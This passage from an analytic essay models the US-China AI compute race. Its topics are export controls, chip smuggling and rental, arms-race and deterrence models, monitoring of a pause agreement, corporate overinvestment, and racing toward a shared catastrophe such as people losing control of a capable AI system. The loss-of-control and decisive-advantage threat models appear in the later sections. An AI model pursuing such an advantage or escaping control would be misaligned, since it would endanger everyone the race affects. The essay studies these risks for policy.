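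The two sets of figures are compatible because Chan's is a share of sales inside China, a market that the controls have shrunk, while Anthropic's compares Huawei with Nvidia's production for the whole world. The main obstacle in both accounts is that Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They have to make several passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one. The factories aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years.

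Substitution can also erode the benefit of a control without turning it into a loss. If China's cost doubles for a while and then returns to 1, the United States is back where it would have been without the control. It loses only if China ends up with cheaper compute than it would have bought from Nvidia. If c2 eventually falls to 0.8, for example, the United States can expect 19.8 in each period, 5.2 less than without the control. It gained 19.4 in each period while the control was working, so the gain from one of those periods would offset the losses from nearly four later ones.

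Smuggling is a quicker way to get chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Anthropic. That is slightly more than the value of the licensed chips Nvidia sold there in its last quarter of shipments, so illegal trade is probably too large to ignore, though one case doesn't show how large the total is.

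Renting restricted chips remotely was simpler than smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the November rule, describes remote access as a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. BIS had already clarified in May that its licensing rules cover Chinese-owned companies outside China (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026), but a Chinese company renting time on someone else's chips had not imported anything. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

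The rule counts all the chips in one data center, or in several that are linked and operate as one. That should make it hard to train a large model, which needs many chips working together. But a company that only wants to answer customers' questions could rent a few chips in each of many unconnected data centers. Data centers that already served Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days to continue doing so.

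Chips that a rival rents are in one respect less of a threat than chips it owns. The provider can cut off access in a crisis, so the rival can't rely on them as a reserve the way it can rely on data centers at home. But the rival can copy a model trained on rented chips and take it home, so the ability to cut off access protects much better against a rival running models than against it training them.

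Finally, China can get more out of the chips it has. Chan describes Chinese labs activating only part of a model for each word it processes, storing numbers with less precision, and redesigning how models keep track of long texts. These methods offset a higher price per chip only until American labs adopt them, which is easier because Chinese labs often publish their methods. Anthropic adds that finding better methods takes a great deal of compute for experiments.

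Chinese labs also train models on the answers of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. Chip controls do not directly prevent it. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the labs' progress, since other researchers recognize their published innovations as genuine. After four years of controls, Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. Critics can take this small gap as proof that the controls have failed, and supporters can answer that China would have caught up without them. Chan attributes the small gap to efficiency, smuggling, rented chips and distillation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

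## Spending over several years and the limits of mutual restraint

The contests so far have lasted a single period, and each country used up its guns in the period when it bought them. Chips keep working for years, so a contest over several years depends on each country's installed stock of compute, and a single year's purchases only add to that stock. Each country can also respond to what its rival did the year before, which can make restraint possible without a court to enforce it.

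### A stock that has to be renewed

Suppose two equal rivals compete every year for a prize, P, worth 100 a year, with m at 1. Holding a unit of compute for a year costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses. Each country adds to its stock, K, until the yearly gain from one more unit, mP/(4K), equals that yearly cost. Each country's stock therefore costs 25 a year, as in the one-period contest, but the timing of purchases depends on how fast chips lose value. The table assumes interest of 10% and a country that starts with no compute.

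| Value lost each year | Bought in the first year | Bought each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 71 | 18 |
| 50% | 42 | 21 |

A country spends much more while building its stock of chips than when it only replaces old ones. A surge in spending can therefore be a one-time move to a larger stock, in which case projecting it forward would overestimate the cost of the rivalry.

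In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) assumes that capital in general loses 7% to 12% of its value a year. He adds that AI hardware may lose value faster, and tries rates of up to 25%. If two countries buy equal amounts from now on, an existing gap between their stocks halves in 6.6 years at a 10% loss and in 2.4 years at 25%.

Growth in the total stock of compute erodes an old lead faster than chips wearing out does. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that pace, chips more than a year old make up at most a quarter of the stock, even if none wears out. If a country with seven times its rival's compute stopped buying, the rival would catch up in about 17 months. If doubling took a year, catching up would take about 34 months.

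A trained model does not wear out, but its advantage shrinks as rivals learn to match it. Sytsma takes 15% a year as the standard rate at which research knowledge becomes obsolete, which would halve a lead in a little over four years. In Gan's model, the follower closes about 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, which would halve the gap in six and a half months even if the follower did no research of its own. Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that stops, rather than measuring it.

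The follower needs a year to close a six-month gap because there is less to copy as it gets closer. At first, copying supplies 81% of its progress, but near the end it relies mostly on its own research. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead in months before the follower catches up.

### Powell's two states

In Powell's 1993 model, two states repeatedly arm and choose whether to attack, with no final period. Powell found conditions under which neither ever attacks, and he proved that one of the peaceful outcomes is better for both states than all the others.

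Jackson and Morelli (2007) explain in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* that the peace depends on the states taking turns choosing how much to arm. Each state knows that its rival can respond before it can change its own arms again, so it arms enough to make an attack unprofitable. The rival does the same, and the standoff lasts.

A simplified version, which is not Powell's own, shows how much arming this takes. Each state has resources of 100 a year, and m is 1. The winner of a war takes both states' resources and never needs guns again, but the war destroys a fifth of the total, leaving 160 a year.

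1. In peace, a rival with G2 guns consumes 100 − G2 a year.
2. If it attacks, it can expect 160 × G2/(G1 + G2) a year.
3. Attacking does not pay if G1 is at least G2 × (160/(100 − G2) − 1).

To deter a rival with 10 guns, a state needs about 8. It needs 20 to deter a rival with 20, and 39 to deter a rival with 30. The requirement rises faster than the rival's guns because a heavily armed rival has less butter to lose. Two equally armed states stay at peace only if neither spends more than 20, which is also the percentage of resources that a war would destroy. If both spent 50, as in the one-period equilibrium, each would consume 50 a year in peace but could expect 80 from a war, so they would fight.

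Powell's later article *War as a Commitment Problem* identifies a separate cause of war, which arises when deterring an attack costs more than the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) similarly compare war, whose winner can stop arming, with peaceful settlement, which rivals must keep renegotiating under the threat of force.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that when attackers have the advantage, states need more arms to deter one another, which makes peace more expensive, and that a quick, decisive war can sometimes leave them better off. The paper also urges caution, because leaders have often expected short wars and got long ones. Even without a war, an expensive enough AI rivalry could tempt a country to try to end it by getting permanently ahead.

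Jackson and Morelli show that the peace in Powell's model generally doesn't last if the states arm at the same time. If both states always held equal arms and never fought, either could save money by cutting its arms slightly without provoking an attack. When the cost of war is moderate, the states vary their arms unpredictably and eventually fight.

Building a large data center resembles arming in turns, because construction takes time and a rival can watch it. Moving chips from customers to a military project is closer to arming at the same time, because it is quick and hard to see.

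### Building until a surprise stops paying

Arms in Powell's model do not carry over from one period to the next. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, says this assumption suits decisions about how many soldiers to employ each year. In his own model, arms accumulate and never wear out. Each state can build one unit per period, and an attack succeeds only if the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's reaches some minimum.

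Both states build until neither could reach the ratio of arms an attacker needs by adding one unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, both states stop at one unit each. If it needs twice as many, they stop at two, and if it needs only 10% more, they stop at eleven. One extra unit matters less as the stocks grow, so the arms race ends by itself. If the build-up would cost too much, the states may instead fight at the start.

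Compute may not reach such a resting point while it grows quickly. If two countries have equal stocks that quadruple every year, one that adds nothing for a year ends up with a quarter of its rival's compute, however large the stocks were at the start. Fearon's race ends because a single period's purchases become small compared with the stock. That would happen with compute only if its growth slowed.

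### Restraint without a treaty

In Powell's and Fearon's models, states keep the peace by arming. Rivals who meet year after year may also manage to limit their spending. In the game with all output at stake, R = 100 and m = 1, each country gets 100 a year if neither arms and 50 if both do. If one arms by surprise, even a few guns are enough to win the combined output of 200.

Suppose each country holds back as long as the other does, and if either builds up, both arm from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next year.

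1. Lasting restraint is worth 100/(1 − δ).
2. A surprise build-up is worth 200 now and 50 in every later year, or 200 + 50δ/(1 − δ).
3. Restraint is worth at least as much if 150δ is at least 100, so δ must be at least 2/3.

A government that discounts the future by 10% a year has a discount factor δ of 0.91, well above the minimum needed to sustain mutual restraint. The threat to arm is believable because arming is each country's best response once the other arms.

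Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a build-up stays hidden for L years, the cheater collects 200 in each of them, and restraint requires δ^L to be at least 2/3. At a 10% discount rate, restraint holds if the other country would notice within 4.3 years. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the leaders leave office, and they don't care what happens afterward, the limit falls to about 15 months. The formula fits best when the gains are hard for a rival to trace, such as customers won with a secretly improved model, since a country that lost its entire output would notice at once.

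Allowing each country some guns makes restraint much easier, because a surprise then gains less. The table gives the results for three caps.

| Cap on each country's guns | Each gets by complying | Best surprise pays | Smallest δ if found after a year | Longest a build-up can stay hidden, at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0.67 | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 90 | 121 | 0.43 | 8.8 years |
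| 20 | 80 | 94 | 0.31 | 12.3 years |

A cap of 10 costs each country a tenth of its income and doubles the time a cheater could go unnoticed. A cap above zero suits compute, because a country with commercial data centers could not hold its guns at zero.

Mutual restraint at zero arming is harder to sustain when decisiveness is low, because the punishment for breaking it, mutual arming, is milder. With m at 0.2, mutual arming still leaves each country with 83, so δ must be at least 0.86. With m at 2, it leaves each with 33, and a δ of 0.6 is enough.

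These conditions show only that restraint can last, since arming every year is also an equilibrium. Fearon also objects to using standard repeated games for arms races, because they start every round from the same position. If arms carry over from year to year, a country that cheated last year starts this year ahead.

### When one surprise wins for good

If a surprise build-up permanently gave a country everything, that country would earn 200 every year instead of 100. No discount factor would then make restraint worthwhile, because the loser could never punish the winner.

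Even a chance of a permanent win can break restraint. Suppose a one-year surprise buildup wins permanently with probability q, and otherwise both countries arm from the next year on. The condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 2/3. At a 10% discount rate, restraint fails once q exceeds about 27%. If a government values the future as highly as the present, restraint fails once q exceeds one third.

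How large q is for AI depends on whether a lead reinforces itself. Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following group of countries in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in hardware. Imitation and saturation shrink the gaps, but the gaps also widen one another, because better AI spreads faster, wider use produces lessons that improve AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when it keeps growing by itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

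When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if the gaps in quality and in use close fast enough to outweigh the feedback between them. The product of the two closing rates must exceed the product of the two feedback rates, which are the rates at which each gap adds to the other. Suppose each gap closes at a rate of 0.2 a year, for a product of 0.04. If each feedback rate is 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If each is 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows.

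If AI speeds up AI research enough, the quality gap widens on its own. In Sytsma's model, any lead then grows, even while the follower catches up in how widely it uses AI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The two groups converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and in 96% of those, improvements in AI quality led to further improvements. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how often the groups converged, so this feedback mattered more than the size of the initial lead.

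The shares largely reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a self-feeding lead from the start. The top of that range assumes that automating AI research quadruples the speed of software progress and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. If rivals copied the whole speed-up, the self-feeding lead would disappear. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor in every task.

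When improvements in AI quality led to further improvements, the leader took about 10 years on average to reach a hundredfold advantage, and other routes took longer. A rival would have time to notice, but Sytsma finds that intervention works much better while the gap is small. A follower can sometimes stop a lead that grows through investment in hardware, but a lead that grows through AI research is generally hard to stop once established. A country that expects to fall behind therefore has a reason to act early, and *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

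### An agreement that runs out

Gan asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In his main example, the leader is six months ahead and both countries stop improving their models for 36 months, but installed compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to pass the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. The capability gap stays the same, but the leader has less time to detect the violation and respond.

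Gan gives each country invented payoffs of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

1. A cheater gets 3.2 if the other country finds out too late and 1.0 if it finds out in time. Complying is at least as good if the chance of timely discovery is about 32%.
2. Keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. The required number of discoveries per month is 0.383 divided by the months available.
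3. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and monitoring costs it 27 times the discovery rate. Neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month.
4. The two limits meet when a country has 6.9 months to respond, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

After month 18.9, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth. This date is very sensitive to the assumptions.

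| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

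In this model, the response time shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze chip purchases would stop it from shrinking. Such a pause would be expensive because the same chips serve customers. Slower growth helps less. If the countries are equal and 12 months of secret progress would be decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 when compute doubles every six months and until month 17.1 when it doubles every nine months.

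Gan counts being overtaken as a strategic loss even if it is temporary. In his example, a follower that cheated from the beginning would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. If only being first to build such AI mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. Gan also models a single round of decisions and notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier.

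Gan assumes that each country would win half of the control in a race, whereas contest models derive each country's share from spending. Under the ratio form, a sevenfold compute advantage gives the leader about 60% even if the exponent m is only 0.2, and at 60% Gan's agreement lasts just 2.9 months. If m is above about 0.25, his formulas imply that the agreement cannot start, because the follower's share is too small for the pause to be worth the monitoring it would need. The formulas give each country the same share in a pause as in a race, so a leader that wanted an agreement might have to offer the follower more than the follower could win by racing.

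## When companies do the investing

Models of an arms race and of an agreement to pause it both assume that a government decides how much compute its country buys, but companies make most of the purchases. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. A company compares the cost of a data center with the revenue it expects, and ignores any advantage its country might gain over a foreign rival.

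Much of what a company hopes to win would also come from other companies in its own country. If one American cloud provider takes a customer from another, the winner profits, but the United States is no better placed against China. Competition among domestic companies can still add to the national stock of compute, so a country may end up with a lot of G that its government did not choose.

### A race for a few dominant positions

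*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models this domestic contest. In the model, companies invest over time to compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Each company's investment lowers the others' chances of winning, and because it doesn't bear their losses, it invests too much.

The number of positions matters. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 model of contests with several winners by Derek Clark and Christian Riis. In a simple version, the ratio form picks the winners one at a time, and each winner leaves the contest. With n equal companies and k positions worth V each, every company spends

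G = mV × (n − k)/n × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

Suppose five companies compete for positions worth 100 in total and m is 1. Together they spend 80 if there is one position, 67.5 if there are two, and 52 if there are three. Companies that believe only one or two of them will survive therefore have a reason to spend more, whether or not they are right. The bank's *Annual Economic Report 2026* suggests that this belief is partly driving the investment race.

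Companies also gain from committing early. With three equal companies, a prize of 100 and m = 1, each spends 22.2 and expects a net gain of 11.1 if they all choose at once. If one can commit before the others, it does best to spend 37.5. The other two cut back to 18.75 each, the early company's expected gain rises to 12.5, and total spending rises from 67 to 75. Each wants to go first, so all three commit sooner, before they know how much customers will pay. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

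### Debt and circular financing

A company that wants to commit to an investment before its revenue arrives needs outside funding. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the same bank, forecast that AI companies would move from paying out of cash flow to borrowing, with private lenders playing a fast-growing part. It rated the risks to the wider economy as moderate at that point.

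Another source of money is circular deals, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab and the lab promises to buy chips or computing from it for several years. In an invented example, a chip maker invests 10 in a lab, which spends the 10 on chips that cost 4 to make. The chip maker has in effect traded those chips for shares, and the lab has compute it could not otherwise have afforded. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses the value of its shares and a customer at the same time. The annual report adds that companies disclose these deals poorly, and that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

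Debt makes the fall worse because AI hardware is specialized. A bankrupt airline can sell its planes to another airline, but if demand for AI disappoints, the natural buyers of a failed company's chips are in trouble too, so they pay little. Sellers with more debt also have to sell more. Rungcharoenkitkul also traces the financial links between companies and finds that one company's failure can spread to others, especially when the network is concentrated.

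### One and a half times too much, or three

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In a baseline meant to be conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level. When demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, companies invest about three times the efficient level.

The efficient level here is the investment that the technology's returns to society would justify. It differs from the joint optimum for two states, and from what the companies would choose if they colluded, since they would ignore benefits they can't charge for. It also excludes any national prize. A government that highly valued a lead over China would set the right amount of compute higher, and would then see some of the "excess" as a free contribution to security.

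A simpler model than Rungcharoenkitkul's shows why demand matters so much. Suppose five companies divide a market in proportion to their compute. As in the earlier example, compute is worth 20√G in total, so the efficient amount is 100.

1. When a company adds a unit, four fifths of its reward is business taken from the others, worth the average value of a unit, 20/√G.
2. The remaining fifth is its share of the new value the unit creates, 10/√G.
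3. The companies stop building when 16/√G + 2/√G = 1, which gives G = 324, more than three times the efficient amount.

If the market grows less when compute expands, new value shrinks but the business to be taken does not.

| Rise in the market's value when compute doubles | Compute built, relative to the efficient amount |
|---|---|
| 74% | 2.5 times |
| 41% | 3.2 times |
| 15% | 6.0 times |

These multiples are high because a company's market share depends only on its compute, with m at 1. If m is 0.64, the multiple in the middle case is 1.5. If m is 0.3, the companies build only 46, less than half the efficient amount, because rivals collect most of the value that each company's compute creates. Competition therefore makes companies overbuild only in markets where compute wins enough customers.

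In the 20√G example, building 50% more than the efficient amount loses only 5, while building three times the efficient amount loses 54. These figures leave out the additional losses from busts in Rungcharoenkitkul's model. The bank's annual report applies the model to two scenarios, one in which AI earns its full expected revenue and one in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. As companies commit more capital, the industry's revenue after investment and debt payments falls, and it can become negative in adverse scenarios.

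Wachter and Wachter interpret the same spending differently. They observe that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, and calculate how large a productivity boom would match the investment projected through 2027. Rungcharoenkitkul attributes much of the spending to the contest, whereas Wachter and Wachter use it to infer what companies expect. Both explanations are probably partly right, but spending totals can't distinguish them, because a company would order the same chips whether it expected a boom or feared being shut out of one.

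### Speed against safety

Companies also choose how to use their compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

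The effect appears in a small example with invented numbers, which is much simpler than their model. The companies have 100 units of resources in total, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed. The chance of a catastrophe is the fraction of all resources spent on speed. The winner gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every company loses 100 if there is one.

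| Companies | Resources spent on speed | Each can expect | Each can expect if it alone stops racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 33% | −11.1 | −22.2 |
| 5 | 40% | −28 | −32 |
| 10 | 45% | −39.5 | −40.5 |

With three or more companies, each would be better off if nobody raced, but worse off if it alone stopped. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff, a market size above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win. The authors think this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions.

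More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk also depends on the cutoff. With few firms, some of the extra money goes into safety and the risk can fall, but above the cutoff it rises. A government that wants to strengthen its side against a foreign rival should therefore care whether a subsidy creates new AI companies or enlarges existing ones. A model with a single G per country leaves out this difference. However, consolidation has drawbacks, such as higher prices, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that it can improve welfare in some environments.

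Gan finds another way to slow a race among labs. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But Gan concedes that published findings also reach foreign rivals, so a country that slowed its own companies this way would give up some of its lead over other countries.

### What the state adds

A simple calculation links the contest between companies to the contest between states. Let F be the company-built compute that counts as guns, and S the compute that the state adds at a cost of 1 per unit.

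The country's guns are then F + S. Against an identical rival it wants a total of mP/4, as in the fixed-prize contest, so the state buys S = mP/4 − F, or nothing if F already exceeds mP/4.

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each state wants a total of 25. If its companies have built 10, it buys 15. If they have built 40, it buys nothing, and the national rivalry has added nothing to spending, even if officials often cite it. An economist who used P = 4G/m to infer the prize from the 40 would get 160, but the true prize could be anything from zero to 160.

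States more often subsidize companies than buy everything themselves. In the 20√G example, companies build 100 on their own, and a prize of 100 makes the state want 146. The state can get companies to build that much by paying about 17% of the price of every unit. This costs taxpayers 25, of which 21 becomes extra profit for companies that would have bought most of the compute anyway, and 4 is lost. A subsidy budget can therefore be much larger than the waste it causes, although taxpayers may still object to the 21 that goes to company profits.

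If the companies have already overbuilt, even a subsidy would add less. Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline multiple would put them at 150 in this example, and a state would add nothing unless the prize exceeded about 110. If they had built three times the efficient level, the prize would have to exceed about 507.

The two countries may be in different positions. Suppose the prize is 400, m is 1, all compute counts as guns, and Chinese companies build a seventh as much as American ones, in line with Dan Wang's estimate of the compute gap. Each state can add units at a cost of 1 each. The table assumes that the American state reacts in the same way as the Chinese one, but the American state never gains by adding any.

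| American companies build | Chinese companies build | Total the Chinese state wants | Chinese state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 100 | 86 |
| 200 | 29 | 83 | 54 |
| 280 | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 350 | 50 | 24 | 0 |

In the top row, China's government is responding to spending by American companies, which invest for their own reasons, so the rivalry appears only in China's public accounts. In the bottom row, the same commercial boom has grown so large that China's government stops trying to match it.

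### Where the public money goes

The American government spends little compared with the companies. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. That is about 2% of what the five big technology firms invested that year. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

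The 2025 tax law may provide a larger, less visible subsidy by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Compared with spreading the deduction evenly over five years, this is worth about 3.5 cents per dollar of equipment, assuming 10% interest and the 21% corporate tax rate. If all $380 billion qualified, the benefit would be about $13 billion, but buildings generally don't qualify, so the real figure is lower. The law covers almost every kind of equipment, so Congress was not subsidizing an AI race in particular.

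China's government invests more money directly than the US government does. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in January 2025 the state added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. These funds invest over many years, and chip factories add to compute only indirectly. The two-level calculation would predict that the government invests more in the country whose companies build less, as China's do. The contrast is weak evidence, though, because Beijing also funds industries in which it faces no comparable race.

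Switzerland spends public money on AI even though it has little prospect of winning any contest. Its two federal technology universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can lead private competitors to slow down, and UChicago Harris names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar approach. But a project can have that effect only if it is a credible competitor, and a small public model probably isn't.

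A bust would let governments buy computing capacity more cheaply. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, proposes that Congress build a public cloud from stranded data centers. Chips lose value quickly, so a government would have to buy soon after the crash, when its finances might be under strain.

### Whether private compute counts as guns

Whether a company's data center counts as guns depends on what the two countries are competing for. If the prize is export markets or influence over technical standards, the data center counts as soon as it serves customers abroad, even if no official directs it. If the prize is military strength, only the share of its capacity that the state can use counts.

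Washington's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews periodically. Presidents have used it to make companies fill defense orders before those of other customers. President Biden also used it in 2023 to require reports on the largest AI training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Courts have limited what a president can do without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

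The government's buying power gives it less leverage over AI companies than the size of its budget suggests. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists government as one of four possible markets for these companies, alongside businesses, consumers and the companies' own internal use. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute over which military uses of its models the company would allow. Such a designation can reduce a company's sales, but it does not give the military use of the company's compute.

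China's legal powers are broader on paper. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and its 2010 defense mobilization law lets the state requisition civilian property. The state also gained influence inside ByteDance in 2021, when a state-backed firm bought 1% of the company's main domestic subsidiary and got a seat on its board. But none of this gives Beijing physical control of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

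These differences can matter as much as the number of chips. Suppose the United States has seven times China's compute but could turn only 10% of it to military use in a crisis, while China could turn 50%. Both percentages are invented. The American lead in usable compute would be only 1.4 to one, and with m at 1 the American chance of winning would fall from 88% to 58%. In that case, a law that made private compute easier to commandeer would strengthen the American position more than a large number of new data centers would. It would also give China a reason to treat every American data center as a military asset.

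Limiting companies' investment in compute would require a different legal power. The Defense Production Act exists mainly to increase what industry supplies for defense, so it is an awkward basis for limiting how many chips a company buys for its customers. A government that signed an agreement to cap compute might be unable to keep it unless its companies cooperated.

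## When faster investment raises a danger both sides share

Arming models usually treat the harm from a rivalry as wasted resources. Many models of an AI race also include a possible catastrophe, such as people losing control of a very capable system, that would harm every country and becomes more likely the faster they build.

### A danger that works like a tax

Take the contest for a fixed prize, with m at 1, and suppose that each unit either country spends adds h to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. The chance is then h(G1 + G2), and country 1 can expect

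G1/(G1 + G2) × P × (1 − h(G1 + G2)) − G1

1. Multiplying this out gives p1 × P − hP × G1 − G1, because total spending cancels in the middle term.
2. This is the ordinary contest, except that a unit of guns costs 1 + hP instead of 1.
3. The ordinary contest gives G = P/4, so the higher cost gives G = P/(4(1 + hP)).

The table uses an invented h of 0.01.

| Prize, P | Each spends without the danger | Each spends with it | Chance of catastrophe |
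|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 22.7 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 24.8 | 49.5% |

The danger slows the race but does not stop it. As the prize grows, each country's spending levels off at 25 and the chance of catastrophe approaches 50%. That limit rises to 67% with three countries and 80% with five.

With P at 100, each country can expect 25, the same as with no danger. The risk lowers each country's expected prize by 12.5, but each also spends 12.5 less on compute. People outside the two countries bear the risk without saving anything on compute. The two countries would still do best jointly by spending almost nothing, which would give each of them 50.

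A catastrophe could also cost each country far more than the prize. If it costs each country D on top of the lost prize, a unit of guns effectively costs 1 + hP + hD. With P at 100 and D at 1,000, each country spends 2.1 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.2%. But each country's expected payoff falls to 4.2, because the chance of catastrophe falls proportionally less than its cost rises.

### Cutting corners on safety

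In that calculation, the only way to be safer is to spend less. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) instead lets competitors choose how cautious to be, with caution slowing them down. The most advanced competitor always wins.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck again affects who wins. Two states each choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity, or how much losing hurts. Both get 0 if there is a disaster. The chance of winning follows the logistic form, so its m is on a different scale from the m in the ratio form.

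When the two states are equally capable, the equilibrium is easy to derive.

1. A little more safety makes winning more valuable, and each state wins half the time, so the gain is 1/2 per unit of s.
2. It also lowers the chance of winning by m/4 per unit, and each lost win costs ηs.
3. Each state stops where 1/2 = ηs × m/4, which gives s = 2/(mη), or full safety if that is more than 1.

When η, the harm from losing, is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 80% at m = 10, where the race is more decisive. Halving η lowers these chances to zero and 60%. More decisive races are also more dangerous in the full model, for most values of its other parameters.

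Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut safety sharply when they learn they are nearly even. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Publishing each country's compute could therefore make a race safer if luck matters a lot, and more dangerous if a small lead would settle it.

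*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The Manhattan Project is the usual historical example. Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and asked for more time to check. Calculations showed this was improbable, but the government was also in a hurry because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

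### How much a race hurries, and the White House Accord

Gan uses illustrative numbers to model a race among three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, over a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Labs that race spend 50% of their compute on this research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set in the labs' joint interest, would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

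The gap is so wide because a racing lab would accept one more month of delay only in return for a cut in danger 33 times as large as the common rule would require. About 94% of the difference comes from the lab's fear of losing the commercial prize. The rest arises because a lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

Gan fits the model to such a fast race, so the model does not predict it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose a 50% research share. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. If the danger at full speed is below roughly 12%, no strength of contest makes labs choose a 50% research share. In surveys, AI researchers' median risk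 estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race.

Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the extra months. If the labs learned nothing from that research, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

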